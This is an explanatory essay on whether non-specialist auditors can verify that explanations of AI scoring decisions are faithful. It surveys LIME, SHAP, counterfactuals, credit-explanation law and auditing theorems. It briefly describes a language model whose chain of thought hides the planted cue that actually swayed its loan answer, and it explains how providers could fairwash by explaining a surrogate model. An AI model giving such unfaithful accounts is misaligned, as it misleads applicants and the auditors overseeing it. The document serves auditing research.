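# Can non-specialists audit whether AI explanations are faithful?

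## What an explanation is, what faithfulness means and who has to check it

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use machine-learning models to score people and to decide, or help decide, what happens to them. These models take their rules from past data rather than from a programmer, and the resulting calculation is often too large for anyone to follow by hand. Computer scientists have therefore developed methods for explaining single decisions, a field called explainable AI, and legislators in Europe and the United States have made some explanations compulsory, notably for credit. The person who has to check these explanations is often a non-specialist auditor, someone who checks AI systems for compliance without training in machine learning, such as a compliance officer, an internal auditor, a caseworker at a regulator or a judge. Checking is difficult because an explanation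 can read well and still misdescribe how the decision came about.

### One refused loan, three explanations

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) reviews what European law requires of explanations. It uses the example of a model that rejects a loan application from someone who has an income of €75,000 and has not been employed for long. The bank could explain the refusal in several ways.

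It could supply a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its influence on the result. In the example, short employment counted most towards refusal and income counted most against it. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both feed altered applications to the model and record its outputs. LIME makes many slightly changed copies of the application and fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the scores. The sum is a local explanation, meant to match the model only for cases close to the one explained.

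SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. SHAP instead divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. Each input gets credit for the change it makes when it joins the other inputs, averaged over every order in which they could join. Suppose the average applicant scores 62, this one scores 48, and the bank lends from 55 upwards. SHAP might give −15 for length of employment, −8 for existing debts and +9 for income, which add up to the gap of −14. The shares add up to the gap by construction, so checking the addition doesn't show whether the individual shares are right. They also depend on how an "absent" input is defined. Its value is usually filled in from other applicants, and a different comparison group yields different shares.

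The bank could instead offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. For example, the bank might tell the applicant that with five years in work, they would have got the loan. This may be true and still leave out most of what happened, since paying off a credit card might have worked too. Fresz and colleagues think a counterfactual gives too little information on its own to someone who wants to contest a decision, and would add a feature attribution. But a counterfactual is very useful to an auditor because it can be checked directly with a counterfactual test, which means changing an input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Here, the auditor would change the employment field to five years and run the application again.

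Both kinds are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the decision. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) points out that such methods only approximate the model, with no guarantee that the approximation is accurate or even consistent.

The last kind of explanation is a chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Suppose the bank gives the file to a language model and tells it to reason before it answers. The model writes that the income is good, but that eight months in a job is short and the bank prefers stable employment, so it would refuse. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text comes from the same model and is written before the answer, so it can influence the answer. But nothing guarantees that the answer depends on it. The file might contain a loan officer's note reading "I'd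 turn this one down", and the model might follow the note while writing only about employment. Researchers look for this with a hint test, in which they plant a cue in the prompt and check whether a model swayed by the cue mentions it in the chain of thought.

### Faithful, plausible, or both

Suppose the bank's scoring model actually relied on the applicant's postcode, and that people in that postcode tend to change jobs often. An explanation that names short employment would satisfy most loan officers because it fits what they know about lending, but it would be wrong about the model.

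Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. These will sound right because the generator learned to imitate people's explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's workings. They think plausible but unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when readers act on them. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than one who sees no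 explanation.

An explanation can also be faithful without being very plausible. Under American credit rules, a lender whose scoring system marks an applicant down for the age of their car must give "age of automobile" as the reason, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. An auditor who judges explanations by whether they sound sensible would question that reason and accept the employment story.

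Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful reader cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. On this argument, human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, whatever the raters believe they are rating. This is a little too strong, because outside knowledge can sometimes expose an unfaithful explanation. A loan officer who knows that the system never receives employment dates can reject an explanation that cites them, without understanding anything else about the model. It is much harder to see how such knowledge could confirm that an explanation is faithful.

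An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. When the answer is right, it highlights random nouns and verbs, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. A company that reports better decisions from staff who see explanations has therefore shown that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

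How, then, does anyone measure faithfulness, when there is no record of the model's "reasoning" to lay beside the explanation? Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers lean on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. This supports the use of fidelity, the share of cases in which a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the model it explains.
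- A model that gives similar results on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so near-identical applicants with the same result should get near-identical explanations.
- Inputs matter separately from one another, so deleting the ones an explanation ranks highest should change the output.

Each assumption looks shaky in the loan case. If postcode and job history are correlated among the bank's customers, a simple rule about employment could match nearly every decision of a model that relies on postcode. The rule would have high fidelity but give a false account of the model. Two similar applicants can fall on either side of a cutoff that exists only in the model. And debt matters more when income is low, so lenders' inputs do not act separately. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions either. They regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn", since any explanation simpler than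 the model must lose something, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and kinds of input. That seems right, but it makes the auditor's job harder, because "faithful enough for this use" needs a threshold, and they left it to the field to set one.

One option is to use models simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree, where anyone can trace the path from income and debts to the refusal. Douglas would restrict fully automated decisions to such models. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and want evidence for any claim that a model is readable before anyone relies on it, because researchers had treated the attention mechanism, a component of language-processing models, as readable by design until later work cast doubt on it. Such evidence is easy to get for a tree with six branches, but may not be for anything larger.

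The errors described so far could happen by accident, but an organisation may also give a wrong explanation deliberately. Fairwashing is presenting an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. A bank that knew its model used the postcode would have a reason to prefer the explanation that mentions employment.

### What the rules ask for

The oldest of the European duties is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences. The duty covers at least decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) traces a long dispute among scholars over whether people have a right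 to the reasons for the decision in their own case or only to a general description of the system. The article does not explicitly require the information to be accurate, but the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with verifying its accuracy in *Case C‑203/22* (2025), which concerned a refused phone contract.

Credit now has its own rule in Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225), *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023). It applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person signs off on the loan. The consumer can request "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and can also give their own view and ask for a review. Under Article 48, member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November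 2026. Article 18 requires accurate information about the consumer's income and expenses as input to the assessment, but it has no equivalent requirement for the explanation.

The EU's AI Act has two relevant provisions, one for the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, and one for the person affected by a decision. Article 13 requires the provider, who builds or sells the system, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The accompanying instructions must be correct and clear, and must state how accurate the system is, but these requirements cover the manual and the predictions, not the explanation of any one decision. Article 86 lets the affected person obtain from the deployer, in the wording Douglas quotes, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

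The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The amendment does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on paper that right kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the section of the Act that defines them was postponed, so it is hard to see how an applicant could use the right before December 2027. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private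 lender that does not significantly change its scoring model may therefore remain exempt.

American law is narrower but stricter about whether the stated reasons are accurate. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the notice must be in writing and must either give the specific reasons or offer to supply them on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible, adds in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, or just tick the box on a standard form that comes closest to the real reason. Under the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which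 contains the sample forms, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

That is close to a legal duty of faithfulness, but with two large gaps. First, the lender need not tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough. Second, the CFPB accepts more than one way of choosing which factors to list. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can give different results. Say the applicant got 10 points for employment and 20 for debts. People who just passed averaged 14 and 27, so debts are the main reason, 7 points short against 4. All applicants together averaged 22 and 29, which makes employment the main reason, 12 points short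 against 9. A letter based on either comparison would comply. Both methods also require a system that awards points factor by factor. Many machine-learning models don't do this, and a lender using one has to get its reasons from something like SHAP.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the agency withdrew two pieces of federal guidance on this on 12 May 2025. Circular 2022-03 covered adverse-action notices where complex algorithms make the decision, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the agency withdrew them as part of a general policy against issuing guidance and did not question their contents. Regulation B's notice requirement and the official comment remain in force. The April 2026 amendments made three principal changes, none of them to the notices, according to Orrick's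 summary, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

Of the main rules, only the American one explicitly requires the reasons to be accurate. The European rules use the words "meaningful", "clear" and "comprehensible", and a reader can assess the last two without knowing anything about the model. Accuracy is arguably implied, since false information about the logic involved is not information about it, and I expect most courts would agree. But a person working from a checklist will still look for clarity, because that is what is on the checklist.

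### Who checks, and with what in hand

What an auditor can find out depends first on what they are given. The least they might get is a document, such as a refusal letter, a vendor's manual or a report on the model. A log of past inputs and outputs is better, because the auditor can look up whether applicants with five years in work got their loans, but it covers only the combinations of inputs that occurred. Query access lets the auditor choose the inputs and see the results. It is the useful form of black-box access, which means seeing a model's inputs and outputs but not its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. An auditor with access to the model itself can also inspect its code, parameters and data.

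| Who checks | What they want to know | What they normally receive |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | Why was I refused, and can I contest it? | A letter, and a short explanation on request |
| The internal auditor | Is the organisation meeting its duties? | Policies, model documents and logs; queries if technical staff or the vendor will run them |
| The outside auditor | Does the system meet a stated standard? | Whatever the contract provides: usually documents, sometimes query access, seldom the model |
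| The regulator | Has the organisation broken a rule? | Documents and logs on demand, with legal powers to go further |
| The court | Does one side's account of this decision hold up? | The parties' evidence, and an expert's report if someone commissions one |

The law comes closest to asking a layperson to judge an explanation when it requires an internal check. Fresz and colleagues discuss a 2011 German Federal Supreme Court ruling, known as ISION, on company directors who rely on outside experts. The director must choose an independent and qualified expert, supply the full facts, and then carefully check whether the advice is plausible. Fresz and colleagues report that legal writers agree the same should hold for advice from a machine-learning system. Some scholars think the director need only compare the result with market knowledge and experience, but Fresz and colleagues argue that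 the director must examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, gaps and contradictions that a layperson can recognise. This requires an explanation that matches the model, which they concede most current methods cannot guarantee. They also concede that laypeople and experts in the business can meaningfully assess an explanation only against what they already believe. As a stopgap, they suggest running several explanation methods and comparing the results. However, the methods may all be wrong even when they agree, and there is no established way to decide between them when they disagree.

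Regulators have the strongest formal powers. Once the high-risk rules apply, the national authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand a system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks have proved insufficient. Under the Digital Omnibus, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can get documentation through those authorities "in accessible language and machine-readable format". Many scholars defend giving individuals an intelligible summary and supervisors the technical detail. Nannini also reports that several of them worry that deep access achieves little if the supervisor lacks the expertise to use it.

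Whether non-specialists can audit explanations for faithfulness is therefore three questions: whether they can tell by reading, whether they can tell by testing, and whether they can rely on someone else's test. Reading is the easiest check, since everyone in the table has at least a document, and it is the one Jacovi and Goldberg argue against. Testing takes query access, or failing that a good log, and enough understanding to choose inputs that would expose a false explanation. A judge with an expert's report or a director with a vendor's certificate has to rely on someone else's test, and needs to find out what access the tester had, what the tester ran, and who paid for it.

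## What can be proved about checking explanations from outside

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument concerns readers, who have only the text of an explanation. An auditor with records of past decisions can do more, because most explanations imply something about other cases. If a bank refuses an applicant for having under two years in the job and more than €10,000 of debt, most other applicants who fit that description should be refused too, and anyone with the files can count how many were. Computer scientists have worked out how far such checking can go without looking inside the model. The limits depend largely on whether the auditor can submit new cases to the model or must rely on whatever cases turn up.

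### Counting the neighbours

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses an auditor who takes whatever cases turn up. It treats a local explanation as a region around the case plus a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions inside that region. The explanation above is in the style of Anchors, a method that looks for an if-then statement under which the model's decision almost always stays the same. Its region contains everyone with under two years in the job and more than €10,000 of debt, and its rule is "refuse". With LIME, the rule is a weighted sum with a cutoff, and the region is a less sharply defined group of similar applicants.

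Write f for the model, R for the region that comes with applicant x's explanation, and g for the rule. Let x′ be another applicant picked at random. Three quantities then matter:

- The local loss is L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R]. If the bank lent to 8 of every 100 applicants who fit the description, the local loss is 8%, and the rule's fidelity within its region is 92%.
- The explainability loss is Pr[L(x) ≥ γ], where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. With γ at 10%, it is the share of applicants whose explanations fail for at least a tenth of the people they cover.
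- The locality, λ, is the smallest value of Pr[x′ is in R] for any applicant. If the narrowest explanation covers one applicant in a thousand, λ is 0.001.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer the explainability loss to a plain average, which cannot distinguish a few absurd explanations from many slightly inaccurate ones. They do not treat any particular locality as ideal, because a region containing only the applicant gives a local loss of zero but no information, and explaining a region containing everyone would need a rule as complicated as the model.

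The auditor receives n cases drawn at random, each with its decision and its explanation, and has to estimate the explainability loss. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this setup realistic because companies try to disclose as little as possible. They mention campaign groups that pool what individual users have received. Such a group would have an even harder task than the auditor in the theorem, because the people who send in refusal letters are not a random sample.

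Their main result is a lower bound. Whatever method the auditor uses, and for almost any population, there is some model with some set of if-then explanations that defeats the method whenever

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants, and ε is the larger of two margins of error that the auditor accepts. The first, ε₁, applies to the tolerance γ. If γ is 10% and ε₁ is 0.2, the auditor may count explanations with losses between 8% and 12% either way. The second, ε₂, applies to the final share. "Defeats" means that the estimate falls outside these margins at least one time in three. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the data needed grow roughly as 1/λ, and an auditor needs about a thousand times more data if the narrowest region is a thousand times smaller.

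Part of the reason is that only cases inside a region provide evidence about its rule, and if the region covers one applicant in a thousand, a sample of a thousand will contain about one such applicant. The other part is that one neighbour per explanation is too few, even with a great many explanations. For example, every explanation at one bank might be wrong for 10% of the people it covers, while at a second bank half the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20%. At both banks, an auditor who finds one neighbour for each explanation will see a tenth of the neighbours contradict the rule. But with a tolerance of 15%, the explainability loss is zero at the first bank and 50% at the second. Two neighbours per explanation would begin to distinguish the banks, because both neighbours contradict the rule 1% of the time at the first and 2% at the second. The proof uses more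 elaborate pairs of models, for which even several neighbours per region give no information about which model the auditor is facing.

When regions are large, a simple method works. The auditor splits the sample in two, takes each explanation from the first part, finds the cases from the second part that fall in its region, and counts how many contradict the rule. The auditor discards explanations with too few cases in their region, then reports the share of the rest whose contradictions exceed the tolerance. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that this takes about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. That also grows as 1/λ, so no method could do much better when λ is small.

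### Why the regions get small

Researchers had rarely measured how large the regions are in practice, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example. The data lie on three spheres with the same centre, one inside another and almost touching. The model approves every case on the inner and outer spheres and refuses every case on the middle one. The pattern is easy to describe because only the distance from the centre matters.

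Linear explanations, such as those from LIME and similar methods, have to separate approvals from refusals with a flat cut. If the region around a case on the outer sphere is wide, the spheres curve away and a flat cut goes through all of them, leaving approvals and refusals on both sides. If the region is narrow enough, the surfaces are nearly flat and the cut fits between them, but the region then contains very little data. This problem is mild in three dimensions, where halving the width of a small patch on a sphere leaves about a quarter of its area. For a lender that uses d inputs, the sphere has d dimensions, and halving the width divides the patch's share of the sphere by about 2^(d−1), or 512 when there are ten inputs.

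According to their theorem, if a linear explanation at such a point has a local loss under 1/6, it covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data. The table applies this bound to an auditor with 100,000 records. The last column uses 738 neighbours, which is enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within five percentage points.

| Inputs | Largest share of the data covered | Neighbours expected among 100,000 records | Records needed for 738 neighbours |
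|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 1,235 | about 60,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 5 | 14.5 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 0.00009 | 858 billion |

With five inputs, the auditor can check the explanations. With ten, the auditor finds about five neighbours, and with twenty, the chance of finding any is roughly 1 in 11,600.

It is easier to estimate how often explanations disagree with neighbouring decisions overall than to find which explanations are at fault. An auditor who has explanations for all 100,000 cases can pool every pair in which one case falls inside another's region. If each region were as large as the theorem allows, there would be about half a million such pairs with ten inputs, which is plenty for the overall estimate but not for finding the faulty explanations. With twenty inputs, there would be about nine pairs.

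The spheres are an extreme case. With ten inputs, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is about 1/358,000 of the radius, and a lender's model may have decisions that change much less abruptly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns. The coverage of an Anchors explanation also depends on how many conditions it contains, not how many inputs the model has. If a third of applicants have under two years in the job, and a third of those owe more than €10,000, an explanation with both conditions covers one applicant in nine, even if the model uses fifty inputs. The pessimism applies more clearly to images, where an explanation of one photograph has almost no bearing on any other natural photograph. For a credit model, the sensible first step is to ask the provider what share of past applicants each explanation covers.

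### Choosing the cases

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude SHAP from the theorems because a list of Shapley values comes with no clear region and no rule. This leaves an auditor with nothing to count. They also describe a low explainability loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust. For example, the employment rule that mimics a postcode-based model would easily pass this audit.

The assumption that matters most is that the auditor cannot choose the cases. Suppose the auditor can instead create applicants inside a region and submit them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average can stray from the true one, gives

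Pr(|estimated loss − true loss| ≥ Δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Δ²n).

For a margin Δ of 0.05 and 95% confidence, n is ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738. It does not depend on λ or the number of inputs. For ten inputs in the sphere example, choosing the cases reduces the number needed from 14.5 million records to 738 queries.

This holds on two conditions. First, the auditor must be able to produce realistic applicants, because the local loss concerns the people who actually apply. Carelessly combining values can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Producing realistic ones may be difficult because there are very few real cases in the region to copy. Second, the answers must come from the model that the bank uses on its customers. Even then, 738 queries check only one explanation. Estimating the share of bad explanations with similar precision requires repeating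 the check for 738 randomly chosen explanations. This takes about 545,000 queries, which is impossible through a web form but easy with a script.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor can establish trust only with more access to the model, and they suggest access to its parameters or even its training data. The calculation above indicates that allowing unrestricted queries, a smaller concession, would remove much of the difficulty they found.

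An auditor who can query the model may also ask for an explanation with each answer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies whether these explanations help. The auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to a particular input, such as postcode, meaning that at least two cases that differ only in postcode get different decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who are identical except for postcode. If the decisions differ in 1% of such pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding a difference, for any kind of model.

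One query that returns a truthful counterfactual explanation is enough, even in the worst case, to check whether a linear model uses a given input. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cutoff, so the boundary between its decisions is flat. Yadav and colleagues define the counterfactual as the closest case that gets the other decision. The shortest route to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it, so each input changes in proportion to its weight. If the closest approved applicant has more income, less debt and the same postcode, the weight on postcode is zero and the model ignores it for everyone.

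The one-query test would not work with the counterfactuals that applicants usually find helpful. "With five years in work, you would have got the loan" changes only one input for simplicity, so it is not the closest approved case when all the inputs can change. It leaves the postcode the same whether or not the model uses it, so an auditor who applied the test would clear a model that discriminates by postcode.

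Anchors help the auditor much less in the worst case. A truthful provider can return a region that lies entirely on the side of the applicant away from the boundary, so the auditor learns nothing beyond the decision itself. Typical anchors are more useful. In an experiment with census data on income, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to reconstruct a linear model with anchors as without them. They also audited decision trees, using the path through the tree as the explanation. On a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, finding a sensitive input took an average of 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing. In all these results, the auditor knows the type of model.

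### When the provider may be lying

The results in *XAudit* assume that the provider answers honestly. If it answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this, so Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are suspect, the auditor can test the explanations, but this can take more queries than auditing without them. Verifying an anchor's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 queries by the Hoeffding formula. By comparison, the 300 pairs above would reveal a dependence on postcode that affects 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend that an auditor who strongly suspects lying ignore the anchors and test the model directly.

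Most people who receive an explanation cannot query anything. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people for the colour of their skin will not admit it. He can blame the wrong shoes or the wrong shirt, as Le Merrer and Trédan say in AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn't work for online services*.

A single explanation from a remote service can never rule out that the decision used a forbidden input. The proof shows how a provider could cheat. The provider first makes the real decision with a model that uses the forbidden input. It then builds a second model that ignores that input but gives the same answer for this one person, and explains the second model instead. For example, a bank could refuse someone over their postcode, then fit a small decision tree without postcodes that also refuses them,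 but for having under two years in the job. The applicant can check that the explanation describes them correctly and fits the decision, and it does both. A suitable second model always exists because it only has to match the real one in a single case.

The result holds even though Le Merrer and Trédan require the provider to always give an explanation that is complete and consistent with the decision. Real explanations are often vaguer, which makes cheating easier.

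The cheat cannot avoid treating people inconsistently. Somebody else with eight months in the job and a better postcode will get the loan, and anyone who sees both files can tell that the stated rule is false. But in tests with a neural network and a German credit dataset, Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer is unlikely to come across such a contradiction in practical settings. This agrees with the sphere calculation, since contradictions show up only among neighbours, which are rare. The established way to catch a discriminating bouncer is a counterfactual test that doesn't use his explanation, in which people who differ only in skin colour are sent to the door.

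### What an honest explanation can establish

An honest explanation can still be uninformative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, imagine a recipient who knows nothing about the bank's model except its type. The decision on one applicant rules out the models of that type that would have decided differently, and the explanation rules out those that would have been explained differently. The explanation is uninformative if the remaining models could still treat any random sample of other people in every way that was possible before.

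By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the model may be a decision tree of any depth, and informative when the recipient knows a limit on the depth. An applicant's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one value with the applicant, such as exactly the same income. A deep enough tree can give each person in a sample a tiny branch of their own, with any outcome, while barely changing the outputs for cases that share a value with the applicant. The applicant's scores then stay the same whatever outcomes the others in the sample get. A tree with at most six levels has no more than 64 endpoints, so it can give only a limited number of people their own branch.

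Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for SHAP and several other methods hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. They also relate their theorems to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), which they summarise as showing that feature attributions often fail to test properties of a model in general settings.

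This standard is severe, and it probably makes matters look worse than they are for a bank, for two reasons. First, the mathematics assumes inputs that vary continuously, so that two people almost never share a value, whereas many applicants have the same number of children or type of housing. Second, the recipient must be able to exclude a model with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave to future work the case of someone who has seen many explanations and would accept high probability instead of certainty. They still think explanations are reasonable for finding bugs. In practice, an explanation needs to come with a fact about the model that an auditor can't get from the explanation itself, such as the maximum depth of the model's trees.

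In this analysis, a counterfactual that only names a case with the opposite decision is uninformative for complex models, because it settles only that case. A counterfactual that is the closest such case is informative for every type of model that Günther and colleagues examined, because everyone closer to the applicant must have received the applicant's decision. Practical software searches for a close case without guaranteeing the closest. Yadav and colleagues point out that verifying closeness can be computationally hard, while one query confirms that the changed case gets the other decision. Anyone can therefore check that the decision changes, but this reveals less about the rest of the model than confirming closeness would.

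Even a faithful explanation may not help the person it concerns to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine the common hope that people will spot errors by comparing explanations with common sense. For instance, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which conflicts with common sense. Even if common sense is right and LIME fits the model closely enough, this shows only that the model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near the applicant, and most models are inaccurate somewhere.

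Counterfactuals and Anchors can reveal a little more, namely that some decision among similar cases is wrong. If two nearly identical applicants get opposite results but deserve the same one, one of the results is wrong, but the explanation does not show which. Sometimes both results are right, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18 and old enough to sign a loan contract. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise finds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

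Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- The bank may hold wrong information. If it recorded eight months in the job instead of eight years, and the model approves the corrected application, the refusal should fall. The applicant needs to see the data on file and to have the model run again.
- Equally good models may disagree. Training involves arbitrary choices, so a bank could train 100 models that are as accurate as the one in use. If 30 of them approve the applicant and 70 refuse, there is at least a 30% chance, on their assumptions, that a model picked from this group gets the case wrong.
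- Relevant facts may lie outside the model's inputs. A student whom a detector accuses of cheating can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes.

None of this requires the applicant to understand the model. An auditor could ask for the first kind of evidence with only a data file and someone to rerun the case. The second kind requires a cooperative provider, because somebody has to train the other models. Freiesleben and colleagues interpret the GDPR as arguably giving people rights to such evidence already, but they don't present this as settled law.

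Proofs of this kind cannot show how providers and auditors behave. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's lower bound guarantees that some model and some set of explanations would mislead the auditor, but a bank may never use anything like them. Le Merrer and Trédan show that a provider can always lie about a single case, but this does not mean that many providers lie. An auditor with the right to submit 738 applications may submit none, or may accept the first explanation that sounds reasonable. Experiments are needed to measure how often explanations of working models mislead, whether by accident or through fairwashing.

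## Experiments on explanations of scoring models

Researchers usually test post-hoc explanations on models that score people from a table with one row per person and one column per input. Banks, employers and benefits agencies use such models, but the best-known experiments rely on a few public datasets about credit, income and reoffending. The auditor normally sees an attribution chart, with one bar per input pointing towards refusal or approval.

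### How LIME and SHAP produce a chart

LIME's explanation of an applicant x is the weighted sum of inputs, g, that makes this total over the altered copies z as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²).

Here f is the model, the squared term is g's error on a copy, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs. The width σ determines what counts as close. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has 0.02. There is no agreed value for σ, and a wider setting can give a different chart for the same applicant.

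SHAP gives input j the score

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ].

Here d is the number of inputs, S ranges over every set of inputs that excludes j, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S are fixed at the applicant's values and the other inputs vary. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the inputs can be added where exactly the inputs in S come before j.

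The refused applicant scored 48 against an average of 62. Suppose income adds 9 points whatever order the factors are added in, so employment and debts together lower the score by 23. Employment lowers it by 12 points if added first and by 18 if added after debts, which averages to −15. Debts lower it by 5 if added first and by 11 if added after employment, which averages to −8. The combined effect is 6 points larger than the sum of the effects each has alone, and SHAP splits those 6 points evenly between employment and debts. The chart shows only −15 and −8, so a reader can't tell that the combination mattered.

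"Left open" has more than one meaning. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, define v(S) as the average output among people who share the applicant's values for S. Other versions fill in the missing values from a sample of applicants, whether or not they resemble this one. Suppose a model ignores postcode, but people in one postcode change jobs often. Postcode can still get a bar under the survey's definition, because it carries information about employment, but it gets none under the other definition. An auditor who sees a bar for postcode needs to know which version the software used before concluding anything about the model.

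Chance also affects the result. LIME makes its copies at random. General-purpose SHAP software samples the possible sets of inputs, because twenty inputs form about a million of them. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also reports that SHAP is more stable than LIME.

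In the main experiment, Patel changed the data preparation but not the model, grouping one continuous input into bands, much as a bank might replace exact ages with age ranges. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but 45% to 94% kept the same class and had a large change in their SHAP values. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. An auditor with one chart would see no sign of the banding, and would do better to rely on the order of the bars than on their lengths.

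### Measuring faithfulness without the true answer

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the true importance of each input is seldom known outside artificial examples. Researchers therefore use indirect measures.

Fidelity compares only decisions, so the employment rule scores well on it while misdescribing a model that relies on postcode.

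A deletion test can expose that rule, because it changes the real model's inputs. The tester replaces the applicant's values with typical ones, starting with the input that the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each step. If the predicted risk of default falls from 30% to 14% after two replacements, those inputs mattered, but if it stays near 30%, the explanation ranked the wrong inputs highest. An insertion test starts from a typical applicant and adds the real values in order of rank, so the risk should rise early if the explanation is faithful. Testers usually plot the outputs of either test as a curve and summarise it by the area under it.

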